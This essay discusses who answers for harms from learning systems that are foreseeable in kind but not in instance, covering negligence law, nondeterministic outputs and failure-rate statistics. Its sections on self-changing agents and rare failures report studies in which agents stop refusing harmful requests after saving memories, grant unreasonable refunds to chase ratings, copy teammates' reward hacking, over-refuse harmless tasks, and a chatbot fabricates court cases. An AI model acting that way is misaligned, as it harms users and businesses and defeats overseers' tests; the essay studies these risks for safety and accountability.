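# Foreseeable unforeseeability in learning systems: responsibility for harms that can be expected in general but not in particular

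## Learning systems, harm and the question of foresight

Foreseeable unforeseeability is the position of someone who knows in advance that a machine will sometimes do harm, and roughly what sort of harm, but not which particular harm it will do, when, or to whom. The makers of learning systems are usually in that position. A learning system gets its behaviour from data or experience, whereas an ordinary program gets it from rules that somebody wrote. Self-driving cars, chatbots and the software that helps doctors read X-rays all rely on learning systems. When one of them injures somebody, its makers often did not foresee that particular injury but did know that something like it would happen sooner or later. Law and moral philosophy both tie responsibility to foresight, so the makers' responsibility depends largely on how much weight this general knowledge is given.

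### Written rules and learned behaviour

For much of the twentieth century, the leading kind of AI was rule-based. Engineers encoded the knowledge of a human expert, such as a physician, as symbols and logical rules, and the machine applied those rules to its input. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes these systems as the more predictable kind, because the same input produces the same output. They are also easier to check. Porter's *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), a philosophy thesis from the University of York, notes that engineers can prove by deduction that a rule-based system meets its specification, provided they can write one.

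People often can't write down the rules for things they know how to do, such as recognising a friend's face or driving through a busy town. Machine learning gets round this by extracting the rules from examples. In supervised learning, the most common form, engineers supply many examples with the right answers attached, such as labelled photographs. The machine produces an answer, and a learning procedure measures the error and adjusts the machine's parameters (the internal numbers that turn an input into an output) to reduce it. After enough rounds, the parameters hold whatever patterns the procedure found in the data. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of correct answers. The machine tries actions and receives a score, often some time after the action that earned it, and the procedure shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores well.

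Engineers still decide a great deal: the data, the goal, the size and shape of the network, the tests that the finished model has to pass. What they don't write is the path from a given input to a given output. (A finished model may well give the same output every time for the same input, so repeatability isn't really the difference. The difference is that nobody wrote the rule behind the output, and so nobody can look it up beforehand.)

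It also matters when the learning stops. Most learning systems stop learning before anyone uses them. Engineers train, test and freeze the model, and after that it changes only if a person changes it. In 2021 Porter put most autonomous systems in this group. Other systems keep adjusting themselves in the field in response to what they encounter. Learning in operation means any change in a system's behaviour after release, whether through updated parameters, stored memory or user feedback, so an assistant that keeps notes on its user counts even if its parameters never change. Testing is worth much less for systems that learn in operation, because the makers tested an earlier version and each customer may now have a different one, whereas customers of a frozen system have the same one that was tested.

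Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, partly with signals that worked as punishments and rewards. He had already taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He saw that the idea of a learning machine might seem contradictory, because a machine's rules should determine how it reacts whatever happens to it, which seems to leave no way for them to change. He answered that the basic rules stay fixed and learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change while the Constitution stays the same.

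Turing remarked that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", yet may still be able "to some extent to predict his pupil's behaviour". He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He expected the remark to apply most strongly to the later part of a machine's education. He also thought that learned processes never make the result completely certain, because a process that did could not be unlearned. More than seventy years later, the makers of learning systems still mostly do not know what happens inside them, but can partly predict what they will do.

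### The lifting robot

Porter imagines one of the best care homes in the north-east of England, whose manager has brought in robots to help elderly residents stand up from a chair. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make the robots safe, and each robot adapts its pressure and speed to the preferences of the person it lifts. One day a resident called Tom signals what he wants in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running in the garden. For no apparent reason, the robot pulls much too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists and leaving him in severe pain. In Porter's example, a carer was in the room watching, and even accident investigators needed detailed diagnostics before they could suggest that the unusual signal and the noise had together caused the robot's error.

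Nobody could have predicted that particular event. No test engineer lists the combination of a strange gesture and a lawnmower, and one who did would also have to think of a vast number of other combinations. But anyone, including Tom's family, could have predicted that a robot of this sort may sometimes pull too hard. The makers could have said so with more authority than most, perhaps with a rough injury rate from their own trials.

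Porter sets the case up so that the people in it look as innocent as possible: they sincerely did not foresee the harm and would have tried to prevent it if they had. She calls such harms "unforeseen" rather than "unforeseeable", and she grants that it is vague how much foresight anyone can reasonably expect from people who work with new technology. If a system has a known rate of false alarms and one of them hurts somebody, Porter counts the harm as foreseen, although nobody wanted it. She counts Tom's injury as unforeseen because it came from emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that arises from interactions among a system's parts and between the system and its surroundings. She expects emergent behaviour to cause a wider range of harms than anybody's risk estimates allowed for.

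That is fair as a general point about emergent behaviour. It is less convincing about Tom. The cause was exotic but the harm wasn't: too much force is close to the first thing anyone would worry about in a machine that pulls frail people to their feet. So there are two things one wants to say about his injury, and both seem true:

- People are not answerable for what they could not foresee.
- The makers did foresee that something of this sort would happen.

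The plea of ignorance is plausible. Porter adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone pumps water from a well without knowing that this will poison the villagers. The pumper is responsible for pumping the water, but not clearly for the poisoning. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of learning machines are often in a similar position.

The pumper, though, doesn't suspect that anything is wrong with the well. Suppose instead that the pumper knows that about one bucket in ten thousand makes somebody ill, but can't tell which. "I didn't know it was that bucket" would be true, but it wouldn't sound like much of an excuse. It might still be all right to go on pumping if the village had no other water, but the defence would then be that the water was worth the risk, rather than that the pumper didn't know.

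The two claims about Tom don't contradict each other, because one is about an instance and the other is about a kind. An instance is one particular harmful event, such as what happened to Tom that day with the lawnmower. A kind is the class of events it belongs to, in this case a lifting robot injuring someone by pulling too hard. The makers foresaw the kind but not the instance, and it is still an open question how far that makes them responsible. If foreseeing the kind doesn't make them responsible at all, the makers of learning systems will hardly ever be answerable for what their machines do, and the less they understand their machines, the better protected they will be. If it is enough by itself, every car manufacturer is responsible for every crash, since they all know that cars crash. Both results are hard to accept. The right answer may also be different for a court deciding whether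 to award Tom money than for a friend of his deciding whom to be angry with.

### Negligence, strict liability and blame

Tom cannot sue the robot. AI systems have no legal personality, so he has to find a person or a company that answers for it. His claim would fall under tort, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful harm and usually ends in a payment of money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes harm of a kind the law recognises. Negligence is the tort of carelessness, and to win a negligence claim against the maker, Tom would have to establish each of these elements:

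- Duty of care: the maker had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in his position.
- Breach: the maker's conduct fell short of that care, perhaps because it left out a limit on the robot's force.
- Factual cause: but for that lapse, he would have been fine.
- Proximate cause, which English lawyers usually discuss as remoteness: his injury has a suitable connection to the risk that made the conduct careless. If the careless thing was leaving out a force limit, wrenched shoulders qualify. A lightning strike on the ambulance that takes him to hospital does not.
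- Injury: he suffered actual harm of a kind that the law compensates.

Sources differ on how many elements negligence has. The Supreme Court of Canada, as quoted on the UBC Wiki, lists four, and treats causation "in fact and in law" as one of them. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, found four-element accounts in nearly every American state, but noted that a draft of the Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, listed only three. Splitting causation into factual and proximate cause is useful for learning systems because the two raise different problems. Factual cause is hard to prove when nobody knows why the machine did what it did, and makers will dispute proximate cause by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

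Foresight also matters to duty and breach. The legal standard is reasonable foreseeability, meaning what a careful person in the defendant's position would have anticipated at the time of acting, so a maker does not avoid liability just because it failed to consider a risk. For proximate cause, the test in Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching outline *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the general type of harm that occurred. This test seems to concern kinds of harm more than particular instances.

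The Law Commission discusses a case very close to Tom's, in which a household robot that cleans and does small repairs injures an infant. Its makers had followed every applicable standard, designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and tested it vigorously. It had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. Nobody can say whether it mistook the infant for rubbish or worked out that the house would stay cleaner if the infant stopped making a mess. The makers would argue that the injury was not reasonably foreseeable. The Commission replies that in negligence even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and that the makers need not have foreseen the exact mechanism. It may be enough that they could foresee a robot that moves around the same rooms as an infant hurting the infant somehow.

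But if that reasoning holds, perhaps every harm from an unpredictable system is foreseeable, however unlikely, and foreseeability no longer distinguishes one harm from another. As the Commission writes, "with AI, unexpected outcomes are expected". Even so, the makers would not necessarily lose. If they took all reasonable precautions, they did not breach their duty, and without a breach there is no negligence, even if the harm was foreseeable. The infant might then go without compensation. The Commission is not very concerned by that possibility, since people already suffer plenty of harm for which nobody is liable. It wants to know whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory before anyone tries to fill it.

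In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal working group backed by the Ministry of Justice, concluded that English law can largely deal with AI harms without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce expects negligence to provide the main framework where a contract does not settle who pays. This would apply to Tom if, as is likely, he has no contract with the company that built the robot.

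Under strict liability, Tom would not have to prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care. He would still have to show that the maker's product or activity caused his injury and, under most product liability laws, that the product was defective.

To blame the makers morally is to hold what they did, or the attitude they did it with, against them. Porter describes moral responsibility as being answerable in a way that opens a person to praise and blame, whereas legal responsibility opens a person to a sanction, which may be no more than an order to pay compensation. Legal liability and moral blame often go together, but not always. Negligence law holds people to the standard of a competent person doing the same job and makes no allowance for inexperience, so a beginner who tries hard can be liable without deserving much blame. A company that rushed a barely tested lifting robot into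 twenty care homes would owe the residents nothing in negligence if the robots happened to hurt nobody, but it would still deserve blame for taking the risk.

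## Why particular outputs cannot be predicted

The makers of Tom's lifting robot could say that it might pull too hard, but not when. Makers may be unable to predict the timing for several different reasons, and it matters which ones apply because more work can overcome only some of them.

| Source of unpredictability | What is hidden | From whom | Would more effort reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
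| Random sampling of outputs | The next random draw | Everyone, until the machine makes it | Yes: engineers can fix the draws in advance or switch them off |
| Opaque parameters | What the learned numbers amount to, as knowledge or rules | Everyone, including the makers, who can read every number | Partly |
| Unanticipated inputs | Which situations the system will meet, and what it will do in them | The makers and testers | Partly: more testing covers more situations, but never all |
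| Learning in operation | What the system will have turned into | Everyone, at the time of release | Not before release, though repeated tests afterwards can catch changes |
| Interaction with people and other systems | What the others will do, and how they will react | Each party, about the others | Partly: trials help, but the others may change their behaviour |

One accident can involve several of these obstacles to prediction. Tom's robot had been adapting to the residents, it encountered a gesture and a noise that nobody had thought of, and investigators then struggled to work out what had happened inside it.

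### The same question, different answers

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. Engineers add this randomness on purpose and can remove it with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token.

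Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even though it should in theory be repeatable, as the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, the company's engineers ran one prompt 1,000 times on standard software and got 80 different answers. The answers differ because computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can come out slightly different from a + (b + c), and the order in which a chip adds numbers depends on how many requests it is handling at once. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other users' requests are in the same batch, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

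These differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which the token "know" was more likely than "have" on one run, by 49.75% to 43.91%, while "have" was more likely on another, by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two texts diverged from there. The researchers ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve. With higher-precision arithmetic the variation disappeared. Thinking Machines Lab's fix, which makes the chip add in the same order whatever the batch, reduced the 80 answers to one but ran somewhat slower. How much of this kind of unpredictability remains therefore depends mostly on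 how much speed engineers will give up to remove it.

But a repeatable system can still be hard to predict. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a model. Most changes had no effect, but a few made the model's internal state jump. The researchers then adjusted the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost tied, and mapped which token won as they shifted the input by up to a hundred-millionth in two directions. About 16% of neighbouring points had different winners, and these differences were scattered across the map, leaving no smooth regions. The researchers had to create the near-tie, and the leading token would normally have a clear lead. Near a tie, however, knowing what the model does at one point is very little help in predicting what it does at the next.

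Small differences can also grow when a model's output feeds back into it. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) describes loops that shrink a rounding difference under some settings and amplify it under others. In an exploratory test on simple additions, 47% of a small model's answers changed when only the batch layout changed. When the experimenters stopped each step's rounding difference from carrying over into the next, the share fell to 0.8%.

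The reliable way to find out what a deterministic model will do with an input is to run it on that input, which is possible only if you already have the input.

### What the makers can't read, and what they didn't think of

The makers can look at every parameter of their model but can't read off what the parameters mean. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), adds that the makers of a neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) can't see what is missing from it either. An engineer who reads through a rule-based system may notice that it has no rule for strange gestures, but a neural network has no such visible gaps.

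*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) states that even experts who have the code, training data and parameters find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine into a decision. Methods for explaining models exist, but their explanations may be unstable and may not be enough to prove what caused a given output.

The same paper gives two reasons why a model may behave unpredictably on inputs its makers did not anticipate. The model may have too few training examples of some kinds of input, so its outputs there are guesses, or it may fit its examples too closely and make large errors between them. Both problems arise because the model has learned correlations but not causal structure. For example, a vision system can fail to recognise an object against a new background or in new lighting. More data and testing help, but the number of examples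 needed to cover the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

Opacity and unanticipated inputs make each other worse. Makers cannot read the model's rules to work out how it will handle inputs they did not think of, and they cannot make up for this by trying every input.

### From coder to creator of "software organisms"

Matthias describes programmers losing control in stages. At first, the programmer is a coder who writes the program statement by statement. She can inspect all of it, so every error is hers and she can find and fix it. With a rule-based expert system, she no longer controls the order in which the machine applies its rules, but this is not a big problem because she can still read and correct them. With a neural network, she has only a large table of numbers and has to test the network to find out what it has learned.

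Reinforcement learning undermines the tests as well, because in Matthias's account the system keeps learning while it works, so it has changed since the programmer tested it. In genetic programming, a computer breeds programs by varying and recombining them and keeping the ones that do well, so the programmer no longer writes the program that produces the result. This case fits slightly less well, because she can at least try to read a program, which she can't do with a neural network. Autonomous agents act where she isn't watching, so she may not hear of a fault until much later. By this stage she has become a creator of "software organisms", and much of the control she has lost has passed to the environment in which they operate.

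Matthias's best example is a system that controls sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey office tower. If there is a conference on the 34th floor for a week, the system should learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, and to stop when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so it discovers which ideas are bad by trying them. Engineers may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually settle at some optimum, but in the meantime an executive may wait half an hour for a lift and miss a meeting. Matthias concludes that errors are a precondition of this kind of learning and "not merely a product flaw", so the system's creator has to permit them.

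Matthias is right that trial and error needs errors, but they don't have to happen while customers are using the system. Engineers can train it in a simulator and stop it learning before release, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is common during development. Engineers can also rule out some trials altogether, for example by letting a lift experiment with where it waits but not with opening its doors between floors. Matthias's argument is strongest where, as with the conference, what the machine has to learn doesn't exist until the machine is in use.

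Learning in operation also undermines the usual way of approving machines. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, explain that regulators approve a type of car or aircraft by examining the first one built, on the assumption that the thousandth will behave the same way. That assumption fails once each copy learns from its own surroundings. After an accident, engineers may also find it hard to tell a design error from one that the particular copy learned.

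Interaction can make even a frozen system unpredictable. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated market in which a trading agent's orders and those of five rivals move the prices it faces next. The agent's makers could not predict those prices by studying the agent alone, however thoroughly.

### Agents that change themselves

The most detailed evidence on learning in operation comes from AI agents, language models that can take actions such as running code or issuing refunds. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves, and used the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that becomes harmful in ways nobody intended. They examined the changes such agents can make to their own parameters, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps in a task).

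In an experiment on the effects of memory, a coding agent built on the large model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software repair and saved the strategies it found useful. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although the model's parameters never changed.

Another experiment simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. One customer's rating therefore changed how the agent treated every later customer. Ten questions in one scenario are limited evidence, and I wouldn't attach any significance to the collapse happening at round 60 in particular, but the experiment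 is a clear example of how such a change can happen.

Researchers gave seven leading models memories of past successes in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then did whatever had scored well before, at the expense of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, they never did. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the experiment shows what such memories can do, but not how often agents acquire them.

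The other routes failed differently. When models trained themselves on problems they had made up, their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. In the workflow route, a search procedure spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to improve its scores on programming tasks. It settled on the apparently harmless method of making three separate attempts and choosing among them. But the choosing step tended to favour the more detailed answer, which can be the more dangerous one when the request is for malicious code. In the tool route, agents built on eight models created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of test cases on average. That experiment had no before-and-after comparison, so it is better evidence of careless programming than of change.

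Agents can become more likely to carry out harmful tasks after learning only from harmless ones. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect memories from harmless tasks on websites and in simulated households, then gave them harmful tasks. On all three benchmarks, every model carried out more of the harmful tasks than before. To test whether longer prompts explained the increase, they replaced the memories with padding of the same length. On one web benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful tasks without memories, 51% with memories that it updated as it worked, and 38% with padding. The content of the memories, not the length of the prompts, therefore caused the increase.

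The proposed explanation is that the agents' memories record how to complete tasks but never when to refuse them. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they also did worse on harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much.

| Agent and what changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, memory (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |
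| Coding agent, workflow (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o on the web, fixed memory (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmful tasks carried out | 37.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the web, fixed memory (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmful tasks carried out | 17.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the household, fixed memory (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmful tasks carried out | 30.1% | 39.0% |

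Most of these models are a year or more old, and the percentages will not apply to current ones, but later work has found the same general pattern. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save reusable "skills" from past jobs, including jobs the researchers had made malicious. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into later, innocent jobs. A likely reason, described in *TAME* (2026), is that an agent can become more capable and less trustworthy at the same time if it keeps whatever memories led to success.

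Lin and colleagues measured ability instead of safety. They gave trading agents experiences in a set order and tested the agents after each one. Most of the loss of earlier abilities occurred in a minority of the sequences. A maker who knew only the average loss would therefore know little about how much ability a particular customer's copy had lost.

More effort does reduce harm. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which cut the share of harmful requests it carried out from 20.6% to 13.1%. Mao and colleagues checked each skill when the agent saved it and again when the agent reused it, and harm in later jobs fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. But somebody has to keep checking. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that a single test isn't enough, because information that is harmless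 where the agent found it may become unsafe when the agent reuses it elsewhere.

A maker of self-changing agents who has read these studies should expect the agents to become less safe as they accumulate experience, unless someone intervenes. The studies are much less helpful for predicting which customer's rating will start the decline.

### Does learning in operation matter that much?

Fernández Llorca and colleagues think that people worry too much about systems that keep learning in operation. They point out that frozen systems are unpredictable too, and that regulators are unlikely to let a machine that could injure someone keep learning after approval if that could change how it behaves. They cite a preliminary consensus in vehicle regulation against continued learning, and the EU's draft AI Act, under which a provider would have to specify the changes in advance or have the system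 assessed again. They therefore advise lawyers to concentrate on missing causal structure and the unpredictability of frozen systems. They also expect opacity to remain one of the worst obstacles for victims trying to prove what caused their injury.

This seems broadly right for cars and cleaning robots but less convincing for software agents. The paper defines continuous learning as incremental training during operation, and an agent that saves notes isn't training in that sense. The coding agent that stopped refusing nearly half of the harmful requests had frozen parameters throughout. A regulator might well decide that saved memories count as learning, but one who checked only for changes to the parameters would miss the problem.

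Their main point still holds, because freezing a system removes only one of five sources of unpredictability. A frozen lifting robot could still have hurt Tom if the gesture and the lawnmower were enough to confuse it, and no one would have known this from a certificate for that exact version.

### Calculating a fabrication

Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) object in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that some output that looks like a random glitch may be calculable. They focus on invented court cases, such as the six that ChatGPT made up for the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 US federal case.

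They model a chatbot drafting that brief with a single attention head, the component that decides how much weight each earlier piece of text gets. Each kind of content has a vector:

- A, undisputed facts: (0.4, −0.3)
- B, sound legal analysis: (0.8, 0)
- C, the unsettled legal question: (−0.2, −0.2)
- D, fabrication: (0.9, 0.5)

At each step, the model computes N, a weighted average of everything so far, with more weight on items that align with the latest one. It then outputs the type of content whose dot product with N is largest. Given the prompt ACCA, it produces A twice, then B six times, and then D, because by that point D·N is 0.477 and B·N is 0.472. This example shows how a machine can produce a long run of good work and then something terrible, even though nothing in the process is random. A lawyer who checks only the first few paragraphs of a model's output therefore risks missing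 a serious error later on.

Restrepo and colleagues chose the model's vectors, and that choice largely determines the result. Because B·D is 0.72 and B·B is only 0.64, every piece of sound analysis pushes the model towards fabrication, and a long enough run of it will always end there. With these numbers, the unsettled question delays the tipping into fabrication, which the researchers say it causes. The same arithmetic gives a fabrication after six pieces of sound analysis when the prompt is ACCA, but after only two when it is AA. Restrepo and colleagues call the model an intentional simplification, and claim only that a mechanism like this partly governs fabrication in real systems.

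Even if it does, calculating when a real chatbot will tip would require the user's exact question, which the makers don't have when they release the chatbot. It would also require knowing which of the model's internal directions represents fabrication, and anyone who knew that would have much of what they need to build a fabrication detector. The calculation assumes greedy decoding, but with a gap as small as 0.005, random sampling could easily tip the output either way.

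Restrepo and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a foreseeable risk of the technology. That may well be true, but the risk is foreseeable because chatbots have repeatedly invented cases, not because of the vectors. Lawyers can foresee that this will sometimes happen again, even if they don't know at which step the next invention will come.

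## What can be predicted: rates, kinds and limits

A life insurer can predict fairly accurately how many of its customers will die next year, even though it cannot predict which ones. It does this by counting past deaths, without having to examine anyone's health. If about two in every thousand customers of a certain age died in each of the past ten years, about two in every thousand customers of that age will probably die next year.

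The makers of a lifting robot can work out an injury rate in the same way, by having the robot lift people many times and dividing the number of injuries by the number of lifts. They don't have to understand the robot's parameters or think of lawnmowers. If strange gestures and loud noises coincide about as often in the trials as in care homes, the count already includes the resulting injuries, even if nobody works out their cause. So as long as the trial lifts resemble the later ones, the makers can know the rate without being able to predict any particular injury.

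### One robot and a thousand robots

Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a lifting robot injures someone once in every 200,000 lifts, and that it does 20 lifts a day. Write p for the chance of an injury on one lift, so p is 1/200,000. The chance that a lift goes well is 1 − p. If the lifts are independent of one another, the chance that n of them all go well is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. Either they all go well or at least one doesn't, so:

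chance of at least one injury in n lifts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

One robot does 7,300 lifts a year, with about a 3.6% chance of at least one injury. A care home with a single robot will most likely see no injury this year, and it has about a 69% chance of going ten years without one.

For the manager of Tom's care home, an injury is bad luck that may never happen. But if the maker has 1,000 robots at work, they do 7.3 million lifts a year and cause about 36 injuries, or one every ten days. The yearly total will fall between 25 and 48 in about 95 years out of 100, and the chance of a year with no injuries is about one in seven quadrillion. The maker could plan a budget around statistics of this kind, though Matthias dismisses them. It can't tell where each injury will happen.

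Some lifts are more dangerous than others because some residents are frailer, but if p is the average risk per lift, the expected number of injuries stays the same. Whether the injuries are independent matters more. Human carers make different mistakes from one another, whereas a thousand copies of one frozen model share every flaw, and a bad software update could reach all of them on the same night. Injuries could still average 36 a year over the long run, but there might be several years with few injuries followed by one with hundreds. A maker who knew only the average would be badly unprepared for that year.

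### What a clean test shows

The maker has to estimate p. Suppose it tests the robot on 10,000 lifts and nobody is hurt. The robot could still be fairly dangerous and have got through the test by luck.

A robot's record of lifts without an injury can be used to estimate how high its true injury rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is p per lift, the chance of n lifts without an injury is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often rule out rates that would give the observed record less than a 5% chance, so the highest plausible rate is the one at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3, so the highest plausible rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 lifts without an injury, it gives an upper limit of about 1 injury in 3,300 lifts, at 95% confidence.

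| Test lifts without an injury | Highest rate the test leaves open | Injuries a year at that rate, with 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | about 2,200 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | about 220 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | about 36 |
| 6,000,000 | 1 in 2 million | about 4 |

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 200,000 takes about 600,000 lifts without an injury, which would take one robot 82 years. A robot with a true rate of exactly 1 in 200,000 has only a 5% chance of passing this test. To have a 90% chance, a robot would need a rate almost thirty times lower. The maker could allow a few injuries in the test, but would then need even more lifts.

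A thousand robots in care homes do 600,000 lifts in a month, so makers may find it very tempting to sell the robots after a modest trial and learn the injury rate by counting injuries to residents. They can avoid some of these injuries by testing with dummies or simulations, but the rate they measure that way may differ from the rate for residents.

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably miss the fault, but ten billion prompts from real users would trigger it about a hundred times.

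### Probably approximately correct

Computer scientists have a similar guarantee for learning. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a theory of when a machine can learn a rule from a reasonable number of examples with a reasonable amount of computing. If a PAC learner gets enough randomly chosen examples, it will probably learn a rule that is nearly always right on new cases from the same source. "Probably" allows for an unlucky choice of examples, and "approximately" allows for the errors that remain.

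The simplest proof uses the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Suppose that a machine chooses from a list of N possible rules and keeps one that fits all m of its examples. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule fits all m examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that any bad rule on the list survives is below N(1 − ε)^m. To push that chance down to δ, it is enough to have

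m = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. If the list has one rule and δ is 5%, this is the rule of three again. With a million rules, the machine needs about 1,700 examples to be 95% sure of an error rate below 1%, and about 3.4 million to be 95% sure of one below 1 in 200,000.

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, doubt that the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning would let a manufacturer certify a robot. Some quite simple families of rules are provably impossible to learn in the PAC sense. The theory also typically assumes that the examples contain no mistakes and that some available rule comes close to the right one, which is hard to check when nobody can write down the right rule, as with recognising tigers.

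Their main objection is that the guarantee, even if it were available, would limit how often the machine errs but not how badly, so the rare errors may still be "particularly disastrous". For example, two robots could each err on one lift in a hundred, one by lifting slightly too slowly and the other by dropping the person.

This is right, although the guarantee does limit disasters, since they can't be more common than errors in general. But an error rate that is tolerable when the errors are small is far too high when they are serious. If 1% of lifts were a bit slow, few residents would complain, but if 1% ended in a fall, each robot would drop somebody 73 times a year. A maker can count serious injuries separately, but because those ought to be much rarer, it will need far more lifts to show that they are. A useful risk profile therefore lists the kinds of harm a system can cause and estimates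 the rate and severity of each where possible.

Marino and Tamburrini add that engineers mostly rely on something weaker than a PAC guarantee: they test a trained machine on examples it has not seen and assume that these are representative. Good results cannot rule out poor performance later, because the machine may have fitted quirks shared by the training and test data. Marino and Tamburrini connect this with the problem of induction, which asks what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. But life insurers face that problem too and still run successful businesses. In practice, it matters more whether there is a particular reason to expect the future to be different.

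### When test results expire

There is often reason to doubt that a learning system's failure rate in testing will hold in use. A maker might test its robot on healthy volunteers, then sell it to homes where many people have brittle bones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that a change in a model's inputs, whether a deliberate attack or an accident, can make catastrophic failures much more common.

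Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much other agents can influence an agent to reward hack, which means to cheat on a task in order to pass an automated check. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models, agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

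These agents therefore have no single cheating rate. A tester who watched only agents with honest neighbours would have measured 2% and been far off for some of the teams. Cheats are also not independent events, because agents copy each other and one cheat makes the next more likely. A company that runs many agents together can expect long periods without cheating, followed by outbreaks.

Test results also go out of date when a system keeps learning in use, as happened with the coding agent that refused far fewer harmful requests because of its saved memories. If a thousand robots each adapt to their own residents, the maker can still combine the data on their lifts, but the result is an average over many past versions and may not describe any robot now in use.

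The maker can keep counting injuries across the fleet. If the fleet normally causes three a month, a month with six or more will happen by chance about once a year, so one such month is weak evidence that the rate has risen. Eighteen injuries in three months, double the usual rate, would be much harder to attribute to chance, since the odds of a total at least that high are about 1 in 190. By then, however, the robots would have hurt nine more people than usual, and a care home with one robot would have noticed nothing.

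### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Testing would take less effort if makers could learn from near misses as well as failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to do this for language models. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic.

Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that a query would produce a harmful output, which they called the query's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether the model's answer was harmful. If the model refuses a query 9,999 times out of 10,000, the query almost always looks safe to someone who tries it once, but its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. Researchers can often calculate this probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, without repeating the query thousands of times.

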